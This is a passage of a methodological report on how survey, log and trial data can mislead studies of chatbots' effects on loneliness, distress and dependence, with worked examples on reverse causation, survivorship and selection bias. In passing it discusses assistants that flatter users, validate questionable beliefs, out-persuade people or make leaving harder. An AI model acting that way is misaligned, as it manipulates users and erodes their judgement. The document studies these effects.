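More generally, b and d in the cross-lagged model do not describe how one person changes over time if people differ in lasting ways (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015, *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*). A researcher who relies on them can find an effect where there is none, get its sign wrong, or pick the wrong variable as the main cause.

A single survey is only a rough guide to how distressed a person usually is. Suppose two people report the same moderate distress today, and one of them is a heavy chatbot user. If heavy users are generally more distressed, she is probably less distressed today than usual, and her next answer will probably be worse. In a model that adjusts for today's answer, her return to her usual level appears as an effect of the chatbot.

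A worked example shows how large the error can be. Suppose stable differences between people account for 70% of the variation in distress scores and 30% of the variation in use. The stable levels correlate at 0.3, and everything else is random noise that varies from survey to survey. Distress never affects use, and use never affects distress. The correlation between a distress score and a use score will be 0.3 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.137, and the model will give

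d = 0.137 × (1 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.137²) = 0.10

b = 0.137 × (1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.137²) = 0.04

Distress appears to drive use more than twice as strongly as use drives distress, but only because use is less stable, so its own past predicts it less well. An effect of 0.10 is medium-sized by the benchmarks Huang and colleagues use. Their results for depression were 0.104 and 0.018, and the p-value for the second implies a 95% confidence interval with an upper limit of about 0.045. Stable differences between the pupils could therefore have produced a result very similar to the Chinese one.

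The usual remedy is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It estimates each person's typical levels of distress and use, then applies the two equations only to departures from those levels. It therefore tests whether people use the chatbot more than they usually do after being more distressed than they usually are. As *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains, this adjusts for every stable difference between people that has a constant influence, including unmeasured ones. The model suits loneliness well, since *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, a study of loneliness and conspiracy beliefs, treats loneliness as partly a lasting trait.

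Separating stable differences between people from changes within individuals can alter a result substantially. *Beyond access* followed older Chinese adults and found that those who persistently used digital technology in fewer ways also had persistently more depressive symptoms (a correlation of 0.56 between the stable levels). Within individuals, though, the path from one variable to the other at a later survey was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.10).

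*Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* notes that the random-intercept model needs at least three surveys, so Huang and colleagues couldn't have used it with their two. The model also can't remove confounders that change over time, such as a job loss that affects a person's mood first and her chatbot use later.

### A year of loneliness surveys

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) is the longest study of chatbots and loneliness to use more than two surveys. It followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months, with four surveys at four-month intervals. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of people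 said that in the previous four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. The first was a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. Isolation on this measure predicted more social use of chatbots four months later, and more use predicted more isolation. The second was a broader and more stable measure of social connection. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

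In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the discrepancy to a difference in how stable the two measures are. She wouldn't expect chatbot use to reshape a person's whole self-image within months, but it might well affect a more changeable feeling of isolation. This is plausible, but measurement error could also explain the discrepancy. A single question is usually noisier than a broad scale, so it measures less accurately how isolated a person already was, and the isolation it misses can look like an effect of the chatbot. The two results also may not really differ, since one estimate can fall just inside the threshold of significance and another just outside it.

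Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, such as a break-up or a move, to control for outside causes of stress. These questions cover some obvious confounders, but no list can include everything that makes people lonely. The surveys were also four months apart, which can hide the order of events. If someone feels isolated in the first week of October and turns to a chatbot in the second, both will appear in the same survey. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

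Distress leading to use is therefore the better supported direction, since it appeared on both of Folk and Dunn's measures. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on young people, similarly finds that symptoms precede AI use more consistently than they follow it. The review adds little independent support, because the longitudinal study it cites for this finding is the Chinese one.

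Repeated surveys don't help separate cause from effect if the analysis relies on answers given at the same time. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who were more socially engaged with chatbots at the start did not have significantly lower well-being a year later, once the analysis held constant their starting well-being and their later engagement (the coefficients were −0.03 and −0.04). The researchers still conclude that sustained engagement predicts lower well-being, because early engagement predicted later engagement, which was associated with lower well-being. But later engagement and later well-being were measured in the same survey, so people who were unhappy at that point may have turned to chatbots because of it.

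### Comparing changes with difference-in-differences

Researchers can also apply difference-in-differences, the method used above to measure the targeting of vulnerable customers, to changes over time. They take the change among people who start using a chatbot (adopters) and subtract the change among people who don't.

Any fixed gap between the groups cancels out. It doesn't matter if adopters were always lonelier, as long as their average loneliness without the chatbot would have changed by as much as the non-adopters' did. This condition is called parallel trends. Researchers can't observe what would have happened to adopters without the chatbot, but they can check whether the two groups' averages were moving together beforehand.

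Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied this method to users of the companion app Replika. They looked for Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika" in the app's main forum, then collected everything each had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in any Replika forum. The comparison groups were people who posted in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who posted in forums about voice assistants, and people who posted in general forums and never about AI.

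The researchers then used posting activity, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress in users' writing to estimate each user's probability of belonging to the Replika group (a propensity score), and matched users with similar scores. Matching left 1,984 Replika users and reduced the largest imbalance between the groups from 0.42 to 0.23 standard deviations, just under the usual limit of 0.25.

As measured by classifiers trained on mental health forums, the share of posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users, depending on the comparison group. The share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points more. All of these estimates were statistically significant, and their agreement across three quite different comparison groups is a strength of the study. Other outcomes were less consistent. Replika users' posting frequency rose relative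 to voice-assistant users but fell relative to both other groups. At most one of the groups can show how often Replika users would have posted without the app.

Yuan and colleagues report that they checked for parallel trends, but acknowledge that their method can't fully account for shocks that occur over time, such as global news. News that affects everyone equally would cancel out when one group's change is subtracted from the other's. Personal shocks are a bigger problem, because a bereavement or a break-up may be the reason someone turned to Replika that month.

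Treating someone's first post in a Replika forum as the start of their app use makes this problem worse. Someone who has used the app for a year without posting may start posting because her life has got worse. Joining the forum may also change what people write about. If its members often discuss loneliness, a new member's posts may contain more lonely language even if she feels no lonelier than before.

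### Adoption during a crisis

When people start using a chatbot in response to a crisis, it can look helpful or harmful even if it has no effect. Suppose a monthly survey scores distress from 0 to 100, and everyone who starts using a companion app goes through the same crisis, scoring 40, 45, 52, 55, 47 and 40. People who don't use the app stay at 40 throughout. The app has no effect on anyone.

| | Score at adoption | Score a month later | Change | Change minus non-adopters' change |
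|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters early in the decline | 45 | 52 | +7 | +7 (apparent harm) |
| Adopters at the peak of the crisis | 55 | 47 | −8 | −8 (apparent benefit) |
| Non-adopters | 40 | 40 | 0 | |

People who turn to the app at their worst moment tend to improve afterwards whatever they do, which makes the app look helpful. If they turn to it at the first sign of trouble, the worst is still to come, which makes the app look harmful. A study with equal numbers of both would find an average effect of −0.5 and could easily conclude that the app does nothing. It would have reached the right answer only because the two errors cancelled out.

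Matching on past distress doesn't necessarily solve this, because the groups also need to match on how their distress would have changed without the chatbot. If non-adopters who also scored 45 at the start usually score 45, they will still be at 45 a month later, while the adopters have gone up to 52.

Monthly data from before adoption would reveal the problem, since the adopters' distress was already rising while everyone else's was flat. Averages over longer periods can hide it. For someone who adopts early in the decline, distress averages 40 over the 12 months before adoption and 43.25 over the 12 months from adoption onwards. A study like Yuan and colleagues', which compares a year on each side, could therefore report about three points of harm from an app that had no effect. The Reddit result may still be right, but a crisis that begins around the time of the first post would produce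 a result in the same direction.

### Taking assistants away

Random assignment establishes the direction of causation because earlier distress can't influence who gets access to an assistant. People in crisis are also equally likely to end up in either group. The OpenAI and MIT trial did not randomise the amount of use, but a newer trial assigned people to spend a period without any assistant.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half had to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant services and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from any device.

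Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.028), a small effect that would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. That group also reported more in-person contact with others and more social support. There was no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being. In a follow-up survey of 442 participants two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

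Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than company, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants displace the small exchanges involved in asking other people for help. Some participants said they asked family, friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI, though only 7.7% of the two-week group's written comments mentioned this.

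Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer (p = 0.021), but the reduction was unrelated to how much time they spent with AI each day (p = 0.965). If hours of use caused the loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. They did not, which is some evidence that the link between hours and loneliness in other studies is not a simple effect of dose. The finding about account age needs care because account age was not randomised either. AI may become more embedded in people's routines over the years, as the researchers suggest, but people who joined early and stayed may also differ from recent arrivals in other ways.

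Participants in the trial knew which group they were in, and those who expected a break from AI to do them good may have answered accordingly. Everyone had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. The two-week group was more likely to complete the final survey of the trial period than the one-day group (85.9% compared with 74.3%), perhaps because its members could earn a bonus of $80 for staying off AI, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. Weighting the data to correct for dropout gave similar estimates.

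### Giving distressed people an app

Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, tested the reverse: whether access to a mental health app affects well-being. They recruited 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe psychological distress and gave a random half of them free access to Mindsurf, an app with a chatbot trained in techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. The app also offers a mood diary, self-assessments and guided exercises. The control group got access six months later.

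Over those six months, access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The rate of severe symptoms fell by up to 27%. Women with access were 35% more likely to have attended psychotherapy in the previous month, so the app did not replace conventional care.

The researchers recruited through advertisements aimed at people in distress. Some of these people were probably near the worst point of a crisis and would have improved anyway, so a before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. The control group answered the same advertisements and would have improved for the same reasons, so comparing the two groups removes this improvement from the estimated effect.

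Most of the women soon stopped using the app. In the first week 82% of those with access used it, but 36% were active at two months and fewer than 10% at six. Total use averaged 242 minutes. The benefits persisted anyway. When Angelucci and colleagues extended access from three months to six for some women, chosen at random, use rose by 39% but mental health did not improve further. The researchers suggest that people learned useful habits early and no longer needed the app.

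If that is right, usage data would be badly misleading about this product, because the falling activity would look like failure. Suppose also that women tended to stop using the app once they felt better. Those still using it after six months would then be the ones who were still struggling. An analyst comparing them with the women who had left would find that continued use was associated with worse mental health, even though the app had helped. This is also reverse causation, but here recovery reduces use, whereas in the earlier case distress increases it.

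### What access can and cannot tell us

The two trials' results don't conflict, even though one found that people benefited from losing AI assistants and the other from gaining an AI app. The American participants mostly used a general assistant to get things done, while the Mexican women were distressed and got an app designed to treat distress. The amounts of use also differed greatly, since someone who uses ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day passes 242 minutes in just over two weeks.

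The main outcomes also differed. Stopping AI use reduced loneliness but had no detectable effect on emotional state, whereas the main result in Mexico combined depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. An assistant that replaces some conversations with colleagues can make people lonelier without making them depressed, and an app can relieve depression even if it provides no company.

A chatbot's effect also depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment by Dunn and colleagues, in which students talked to a supportive chatbot, talked to a randomly chosen student or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. A chatbot might therefore help someone who has nobody to talk to, but leave another person worse off if it replaces time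 with friends.

Both trials support a causal claim, but only about access to a product. The browser extension removed flattery, good advice and help with spreadsheets together, and also freed the time people had spent on them. It blocked assistants from many companies, so the result can't be attributed to ChatGPT alone. In Mexico, the women received a chatbot together with a diary and exercises, and the trial did not test which of these helped them. To learn whether a particular behaviour makes people lonelier, researchers have to keep access the same and vary the behaviour, as in the experiment that compared sycophantic and neutral versions of one model.

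## Survivorship among users who stay

A company's latest logs cover only people who still use its assistant. Survivorship bias is the selection bias from studying only those people and treating them as typical of everyone who started. It can hide benefits, as it would for the Mexican mental health app if women stopped using it once they felt better.

Survivorship can also hide harm. Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant, and its bad advice upsets 100 of them in the first month. Of those 100, 80 leave, and so do 90 of the other 900. A survey of the remaining 830 will find only 20 people whom the assistant has upset, or 2.4% instead of 10%. If the advice had been bad enough to drive out all 100, the survey would have found no harm.

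### Dependence that seems to grow with tenure

The bias is in the opposite direction when people who are emotionally attached to an assistant stay longer than everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people start in the same month. Attached users make up 200 of them from the start, and 80% of these users stay from each month to the next. The other 800 are casual users, and 40% of them stay from each month to the next. A classifier for emotional dependence flags 10% of attached users' conversations and 1% of casual users' conversations, and everyone who stays has the same number of conversations.

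| Months since start | Attached users | Casual users | Attached share | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 20% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 160 | 320 | 33% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 128 | 128 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 102 | 51 | 67% | 7.0% |

After three months the flagged rate is two and a half times as high, although no user has changed and the assistant treats everyone as it did at the start. A plot of these rates against tenure would look like strong evidence that the assistant makes people dependent. But the number of flagged conversations has fallen, from 280 a month to about 108 if each user has ten conversations a month.

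If 1,000 people like these signed up every month, the flagged rate across all the company's users would also climb, from 2.8% towards 4.9%, as attached users accumulated. In the trial that had people give up AI, the same kind of sorting could partly explain why loneliness fell more among those with older accounts.

Some evidence suggests that attached users stay longer. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues found that 108 of the 439 people who answered their second survey had stopped using Character.AI. Respondents who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it (odds ratio 1.95). The intensity scale covered time spent and attachment, including whether people would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. However, people who used the app mainly for companionship were no more likely to stay than others (odds ratio 1.03).

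Leaving out the people who quit can change the apparent trend in this survey. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described their relationship with them as some form of companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%) over the year. Including the 108 quitters, who no longer had a chatbot for company, lowers the second figure to 49%. If 52% of the quitters had also described companionship at the start, it became slightly less common among all 439 people who returned. The 331 did change, but that change may be part of the reason they kept using chatbots.

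### Long-term users of a drug

Drug safety researchers know this problem well, because people who have taken a drug for years are mostly people it suits. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* explains that people prone to side effects may stop treatment or fall ill before a study begins, leaving a healthier group who tolerate the drug. *Pharmacoepidemiology for nephrologists* notes that the bias can also run the other way, since people who stay on a treatment may be sicker than those who take it briefly. Similarly, people who keep returning to a chatbot may be lonelier than those who use it briefly.

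The best-known case is hormone therapy for menopause. In a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies, women taking oestrogen and progestin had about a third less coronary heart disease than other women (relative risk 0.66). *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* recounts that in 2002 a randomised trial of more than 16,000 women found more heart disease among those on the therapy (hazard ratio 1.29).

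According to *Point*, a paper on whether epidemiologists should follow people only from first exposure, the trials showed a higher risk of heart disease in the first years of use. The observational studies had started with women already on the therapy, most of whom were past that period. One of these studies had suggested that the therapy protected women from heart disease. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of that study's data, which compared women who started the therapy with women who didn't and found an increase in risk similar to the trial's.

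The remedy is therefore to follow everyone from first use. Ray (2003) popularised this approach in *Evaluating Medication Effects Outside of Clinical Trials*. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) explains that a new user is usually someone who has gone without the drug for a minimum period, such as 12 months, before starting it. Following new users lets researchers record their characteristics before treatment starts and detect early harms.

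A first-use cohort for an assistant would include someone who disliked it and quit after two days. The analyst would still count her a year later, and may have to contact her because she would no longer appear in the logs. Such cohorts are smaller than the full set of users, and analysts must wait a year to learn about a year of use. New users of one assistant may also have used another for years.

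*Point* describes an alternative that keeps existing users but groups them by how long they have been using the drug. When researchers did this with observational data on hormone therapy, the results agreed with the trial. For an assistant, this would mean comparing only people who have used it for the same length of time. The analyst would then not mistake a difference in length of use for a difference in behaviour, but the method can't recover the people who left early.

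Following people from first use doesn't remove confounding, since a crisis may have made them start. Drug researchers often compare people who start one treatment with people who start another for the same condition, which Her and colleagues say reduces this confounding. An analyst could similarly compare new users of two companion apps.

### Stable habits and changing averages

New users can shift an average as easily as departing users can. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) separated changes in individual users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from changes in who was using it between April and September 2024. Their data did not identify users' first conversations, so they excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months and treated the rest as new.

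They then took one sample of about 1,000 conversations from each day, which showed how the average conversation changed, and another of every conversation from 11,905 users. For each person in the second sample, they divided the days of use into quarters and compared the first with the last. The same people appear in both quarters, so users leaving can't change the mix of people between the two.

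Across the population, the average number of messages a user sent per conversation rose by about 50%, but moderately active users sent fewer messages per conversation as they continued using Copilot. Individual users' sentences became 6% to 10% longer, while average sentence length across the population rose about three times as much.

To find out why, Hicke and Tomlinson looked at people who used Copilot on only one to four days, and so had little time to change, and grouped them by when they first appeared. Later arrivals behaved differently from earlier ones, and the differences matched the trend in the population. New users with different habits had therefore changed the averages.

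The most active users also differed from the least active early on, talking more about programming and making less small talk (about 1.5% of conversations compared with 2.4%). If most people who stay with a general assistant use it for work, its flagged rate for emotional dependence could fall with tenure, unlike the rate in the example above. An analyst therefore can't tell the direction of the bias without knowing who stays with a particular product.

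People used Copilot for roughly 10% to 30% fewer purposes in the last quarter of their use than in the first. Someone who stops using it for anything except relationship advice will have a higher rate of flagged conversations, even if the conversations about relationships stay the same.

The study also didn't measure any of the outcomes that matter most for manipulation, such as dependence or distress. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that individuals may have changed in ways that cancel out in the average. Their results are a good reason to check for user turnover before attributing a trend to an assistant's influence, but they don't show that assistants leave people unchanged.

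Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their data. WildChat users resembled Copilot's most active users more than Copilot's least active ones, so researchers who rely on WildChat may be studying unusually committed people. WildChat also identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses, which means a person who changes networks can look like one user leaving and another arriving.

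### Modelling who drops out of a study

Surveys also lose people, who may differ from the people an app loses. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants between the first survey and the second. About 95% of those lost were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. People who had used chatbots more intensively and people with higher well-being were less likely to return to the survey. But among those who did return, the more intensive users were more likely to have kept using the app.

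Survivorship can distort even a simple comparison of averages. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those who returned for the second. Those who returned probably had lower life satisfaction to begin with, so the difference between the averages probably overstates any decline.

Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection model to correct for dropout. The model first predicts whether each original participant will return, using predictors including well-being, chatbot use, age, gender, relationship status and number of tasks completed on Prolific. This gives each person a score, z, which a normal curve converts into a probability of returning, Φ(z).

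The second step is to calculate a quantity called the inverse Mills ratio for each person who returned:

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. Someone with an 80% predicted chance of returning has a λ of 0.35, while someone with a 20% chance has a λ of 1.40. If the second person returned anyway, she probably had a reason the survey did not record, such as a lot of free time. λ estimates how strong these unrecorded reasons were.

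In the last step, the researchers add λ to the equation that predicts well-being. If the unrecorded reasons for returning are also related to well-being, λ will capture that relationship, which would otherwise distort the estimated effect of chatbot use. In Zhang and colleagues' main well-being equations, the coefficient on λ was close to zero (for example, 0.01, p = 0.81), so there was no sign that this kind of selection had affected those results. The coefficient was clearly positive in the equations for self-reported companionship use and self-disclosure at follow-up (0.21 and 0.18), so selection seems to have mattered more there.

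The correction assumes that unrecorded influences on returning and on the outcome jointly follow a normal distribution. It also needs a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Without one, λ adds little beyond the predictors already in the model, and the correction depends almost entirely on the assumption of normality.

In this study, the most plausible such variable is the number of tasks completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who returned. But someone who does hundreds of paid surveys may be short of work or company, so the number may also be related to well-being. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't eliminate bias from unobserved factors.

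The main analysis kept the 108 people who had quit the app and set their chatbot use to zero. Excluding them strengthened the negative association between intensity of use and well-being at follow-up from −0.08 to −0.12. The conclusion was the same either way, but a study that can recruit only current users cannot make this comparison.

### Bounding the effect of dropout

If researchers have assigned people to groups at random, they can work out how much unequal dropout could have changed the result. In 2009, the economist David Lee proposed a method for doing this, now known as Lee bounds.

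Suppose a company randomly gives 1,000 new users version A of an assistant and another 1,000 version B. After a month, 900 people still use A, of whom 180 (20%) are distressed, and 800 still use B, of whom 120 (15%) are distressed. A appears to raise the rate of distress by 5 percentage points. But A's remaining users include about 100 people who would have left if they had received B, and nobody knows which ones they are.

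Lee's method calculates the effect at both extremes. If all 100 are distressed, removing them leaves 80 distressed people out of 800, or 10%, and A appears to reduce distress by 5 points. If none of them is distressed, removing them leaves 180 out of 800, or 22.5%, and A appears to increase distress by 7.5 points. The true effect could therefore be an increase or a decrease. If B had instead kept 880 users, again with 15% distressed, the analyst would remove only 20 people from A, and the bounds would be increases of 3.2 and 5.5 points.

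The bounds describe only people who would have stayed with either version, so they omit anyone whom one version would have driven away. The method also assumes that switching from B to A never makes anyone less likely to stay. This could easily be false for a flattering assistant, which might keep some lonely users but put off people who find it cloying.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, applied Lee bounds to experiments on persuasion. They randomly assigned participants to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and in most experiments measured how far the conversation moved participants' political attitudes. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI moved attitudes 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did.

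Between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants in each experiment dropped out after the researchers matched them with a partner. In two of the four experiments, more people dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI. If stubborn people were the most likely to leave the human persuaders, those who remained would have been easier to persuade, and the comparison would have understated AI's advantage. It would have overstated that advantage if persuadable people were the ones who left. The estimated advantage remained positive even at the lower bound, so unequal dropout can't explain it.

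Ordinary use of an assistant involves far more dropout than this. If one version keeps 50% of its new users and another keeps 40%, the analyst has to remove a fifth of the people who stayed with the first. The resulting bounds will often be too wide to show whether the version did harm. Without random assignment, the bounds also do not account for differences that existed between the groups at the start.

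### Checks an analyst can run

An analyst who sees a flagged rate rise with tenure can start by comparing the same users over time. In the retention example, none of the 153 or so people who remain after three months changed. Their flagged rate is 7.0%, the same as in their first month.

This check can fail if people leave because they have changed. Suppose 100 users all start with a flagged rate of 5%. Half rise to 8%, while the other half fall to 2%, lose interest and leave. The rate among those who stay rises from 5% to 8%, but the average change among all 100 is zero. It therefore helps to compare each person's first conversations with their last, whether or not they stayed, as Hicke and Tomlinson did.

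Logs don't record what happens to people after they leave, so researchers have to ask them. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between the groups. Four weeks later they surveyed the participants again, whether or not the participants had continued, and 65 people from each group replied.

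After the trial, only 14 of the 65 people in the chatbot group (22%) used Replika, while 40 of the 65 in the other group (62%) kept playing word games. Replika's later logs would therefore have missed most of the chatbot group. People who seek out a companion app would probably stay longer than these participants, who were chosen by the researchers to use Replika and paid to use it. The trial was also too small to detect rare harms, but it shows that researchers can reach people who have stopped using an app.

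Exit surveys are a cheaper way to learn whether people leave because they found the assistant useless, felt it was taking over their life or no longer needed it. The answers will be incomplete, because someone who stops opening the app never reaches a cancellation page, and an angry user may be more willing to reply than a bored one. Paying a random sample of people with inactive accounts to answer the same questions would reach some of the people the exit survey missed.

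Companies should also compare dropout by version, separately for different kinds of user. If a new version raises monthly retention among the attached users in the example from 80% to 90% and changes nothing else, the flagged rate after three months will be 7.7% instead of 7.0%, even though every conversation is as likely to be flagged as before. If the company assigned the versions at random, the longer stay is still an effect of the new version. But the company can't tell from retention figures alone whether those users stayed because the new version helped them or because it made leaving harder.

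## Trends over time: seasons, user mix and product changes

A flagged rate can rise from month to month because of changes in which users stay, but school holidays, news stories and new features can also raise it. These often coincide with the release of a new model. In a study of Claude published in January 2026, for example, Sharma and colleagues found a sharp rise close to a release and tried several explanations for it.

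### What the Claude study counted

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their main measure was *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation to lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who creates the potential for disempowerment by controlling prescriptions and shaping what the patient understands about her health. Whether the patient ends up disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in her interests.

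A language model rated each conversation from none to severe on three scales: distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. The beliefs scale mostly concerns what the assistant does. For example, a conversation counts as moderate if the assistant validates questionable beliefs. The other two scales depend heavily on what the user does. A conversation counts as moderate for value judgements if the user regularly relies on the assistant to decide what is right or wrong, and for actions if the user regularly hands over significant decisions. If more people began asking Claude "what should I do?", the rates on these two scales could rise even if Claude answered every message as before.

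### The rise around June 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time but keeps rated ones longer, so the researchers sampled 563,612 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The sample included about 42,857 conversations a month from October 2024 to October 2025 and a smaller number from November 2025. The share of conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential rose over the period but stayed below 10%. The sharpest increase came around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in late May.

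Sharma and colleagues first checked whether people had begun to rate conversations on riskier topics. The six topics with the highest rates of disempowerment potential, which include mental health and personal relationships, took up a growing share of the sample. But disempowerment potential also became more common within those topics, so a shift between topics can't fully explain the rise, though a shift within a broad topic such as mental health still could.

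Signs of user vulnerability also rose steeply, with moderate vulnerability reaching about 4% of rated conversations by November 2025. The researchers offer three explanations but can't separate them. People's lives may have become harder, though the researchers consider this unlikely because they see no reason to expect such a clear trend in the population. People may also have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. Any of these could raise the flagged rate without a change in Claude's behaviour, although a warmer version of Claude could also make people more willing to confide.

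The timing is also ambiguous. A new version behaves differently from the day people get it, so a change in behaviour alone should produce a step in the flagged rate. The researchers saw an increase that built up over several months, and concluded that the release could not fully explain it. This is fair evidence against the simplest explanation, but if the release changed users' habits, that effect would also build up slowly. For example, someone who likes how the new version handled a quarrel in June may ask it about her marriage in August. Monthly figures also cannot rule out a small step, because a step in late May would appear as a jump between May and June.

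Sharma and colleagues decline to attribute the rise to any model version, and they have no good way to do so with their data. The rise also does not show that harm increased by the same amount. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs reached about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025 and then partly declined, while the researchers report no such decline in disempowerment potential. However, these signs are rare, and the researchers had only a handful of real examples for checking the classifier that detects them.

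### How rating changes the sample

People rate a conversation when something about it prompts them to. If a better model makes fewer ordinary mistakes, such as writing code that doesn't run, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them. Personal conversations will then make up a larger share of the ratings, even if the number of personal conversations hasn't increased.

The Claude data give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Thumbs-down ratings fell from 24.3% of the sample in October 2024 to 16.3% a year later. Suppose this happened only because people stopped complaining about mistakes Claude no longer made, while the numbers of thumbs-up ratings and flagged conversations stayed the same. The total number of ratings would have fallen by about 10%, and a flagged rate of 5% would have risen to 5.5%. Under these assumptions, fewer complaints would explain only a small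 part of a large rise in the flagged rate.

But satisfied users can stop rating too. A programmer who used to click thumbs-up whenever the code worked may stop once working code is unremarkable, and software development did decline as a share of Claude's rated conversations. Something similar seems to have happened on Reddit. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on the site's main ChatGPT forum. Programming's share of posts fell from 5.0% in January 2023 to 1.6% in November 2025. The researchers suggest that people stopped posting about such uses partly because the uses had become routine.

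This kind of dilution can double a flagged rate only if the total number of ratings halves. On Reddit, posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0% of the total. Dilution alone could produce that rise only if the total number of posts fell by more than three quarters. Dai and colleagues found that the volume of posts did not follow the trends in their main topics, so dilution is a poor explanation for the Reddit data. Readers can't make the same check for Claude, because the researchers drew samples of equal size and did not report how many ratings people gave each month. Dilution by programmers also wouldn't explain the rise within topics such as mental health.

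### Why flagged conversations get more thumbs-up

Selection also complicates the finding that conversations with disempowerment potential get more thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes prefer such conversations, at least in the short term. The finding could also arise because satisfied and dissatisfied people differ in how often they rate conversations.

Suppose 1,000 people seek reassurance and 1,000 seek information, and 80% of each group are pleased with what they get. Among the reassurance seekers, 5% of the pleased click thumbs-up and 2% of the disappointed click thumbs-down. Among the information seekers, those rates are 3% and 6%. The reassurance seekers give 40 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down (91% positive), and the information seekers give 24 and 12 (67% positive), although the two groups are equally satisfied.

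The researchers found the same pattern in every topic, so it doesn't arise merely because programmers and people with relationship problems rate conversations differently. But within a topic, people who want to be agreed with can also rate conversations differently from people who want to be corrected. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less accommodating one.

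Timing also contributes a little to the association between flags and approval. Thumbs-up ratings and flagged conversations both became more common over the year, so flagged conversations come disproportionately from months when users rated conversations more generously. If the flagged rate doubled in June 2025 and had no connection with approval within any month, flagged conversations would still be 80.7% positive over the whole period, compared with 79.8% for all conversations. Comparing conversations only with others from the same month would remove this gap.

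Time trends are a bigger problem for a related analysis, which correlated each topic's monthly popularity with its monthly rate of disempowerment potential. The coefficient was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. A positive correlation would be expected if people were drawn to topics where Claude was becoming more disempowering. But two measures that climb over the same 14 months will be strongly correlated, whatever the reason. Sharma and colleagues add that the correlation could be positive even if people disliked disempowerment in every topic. If models became more disempowering everywhere, the topics where people minded least would gain in relative popularity.

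### Seasons, news and new features

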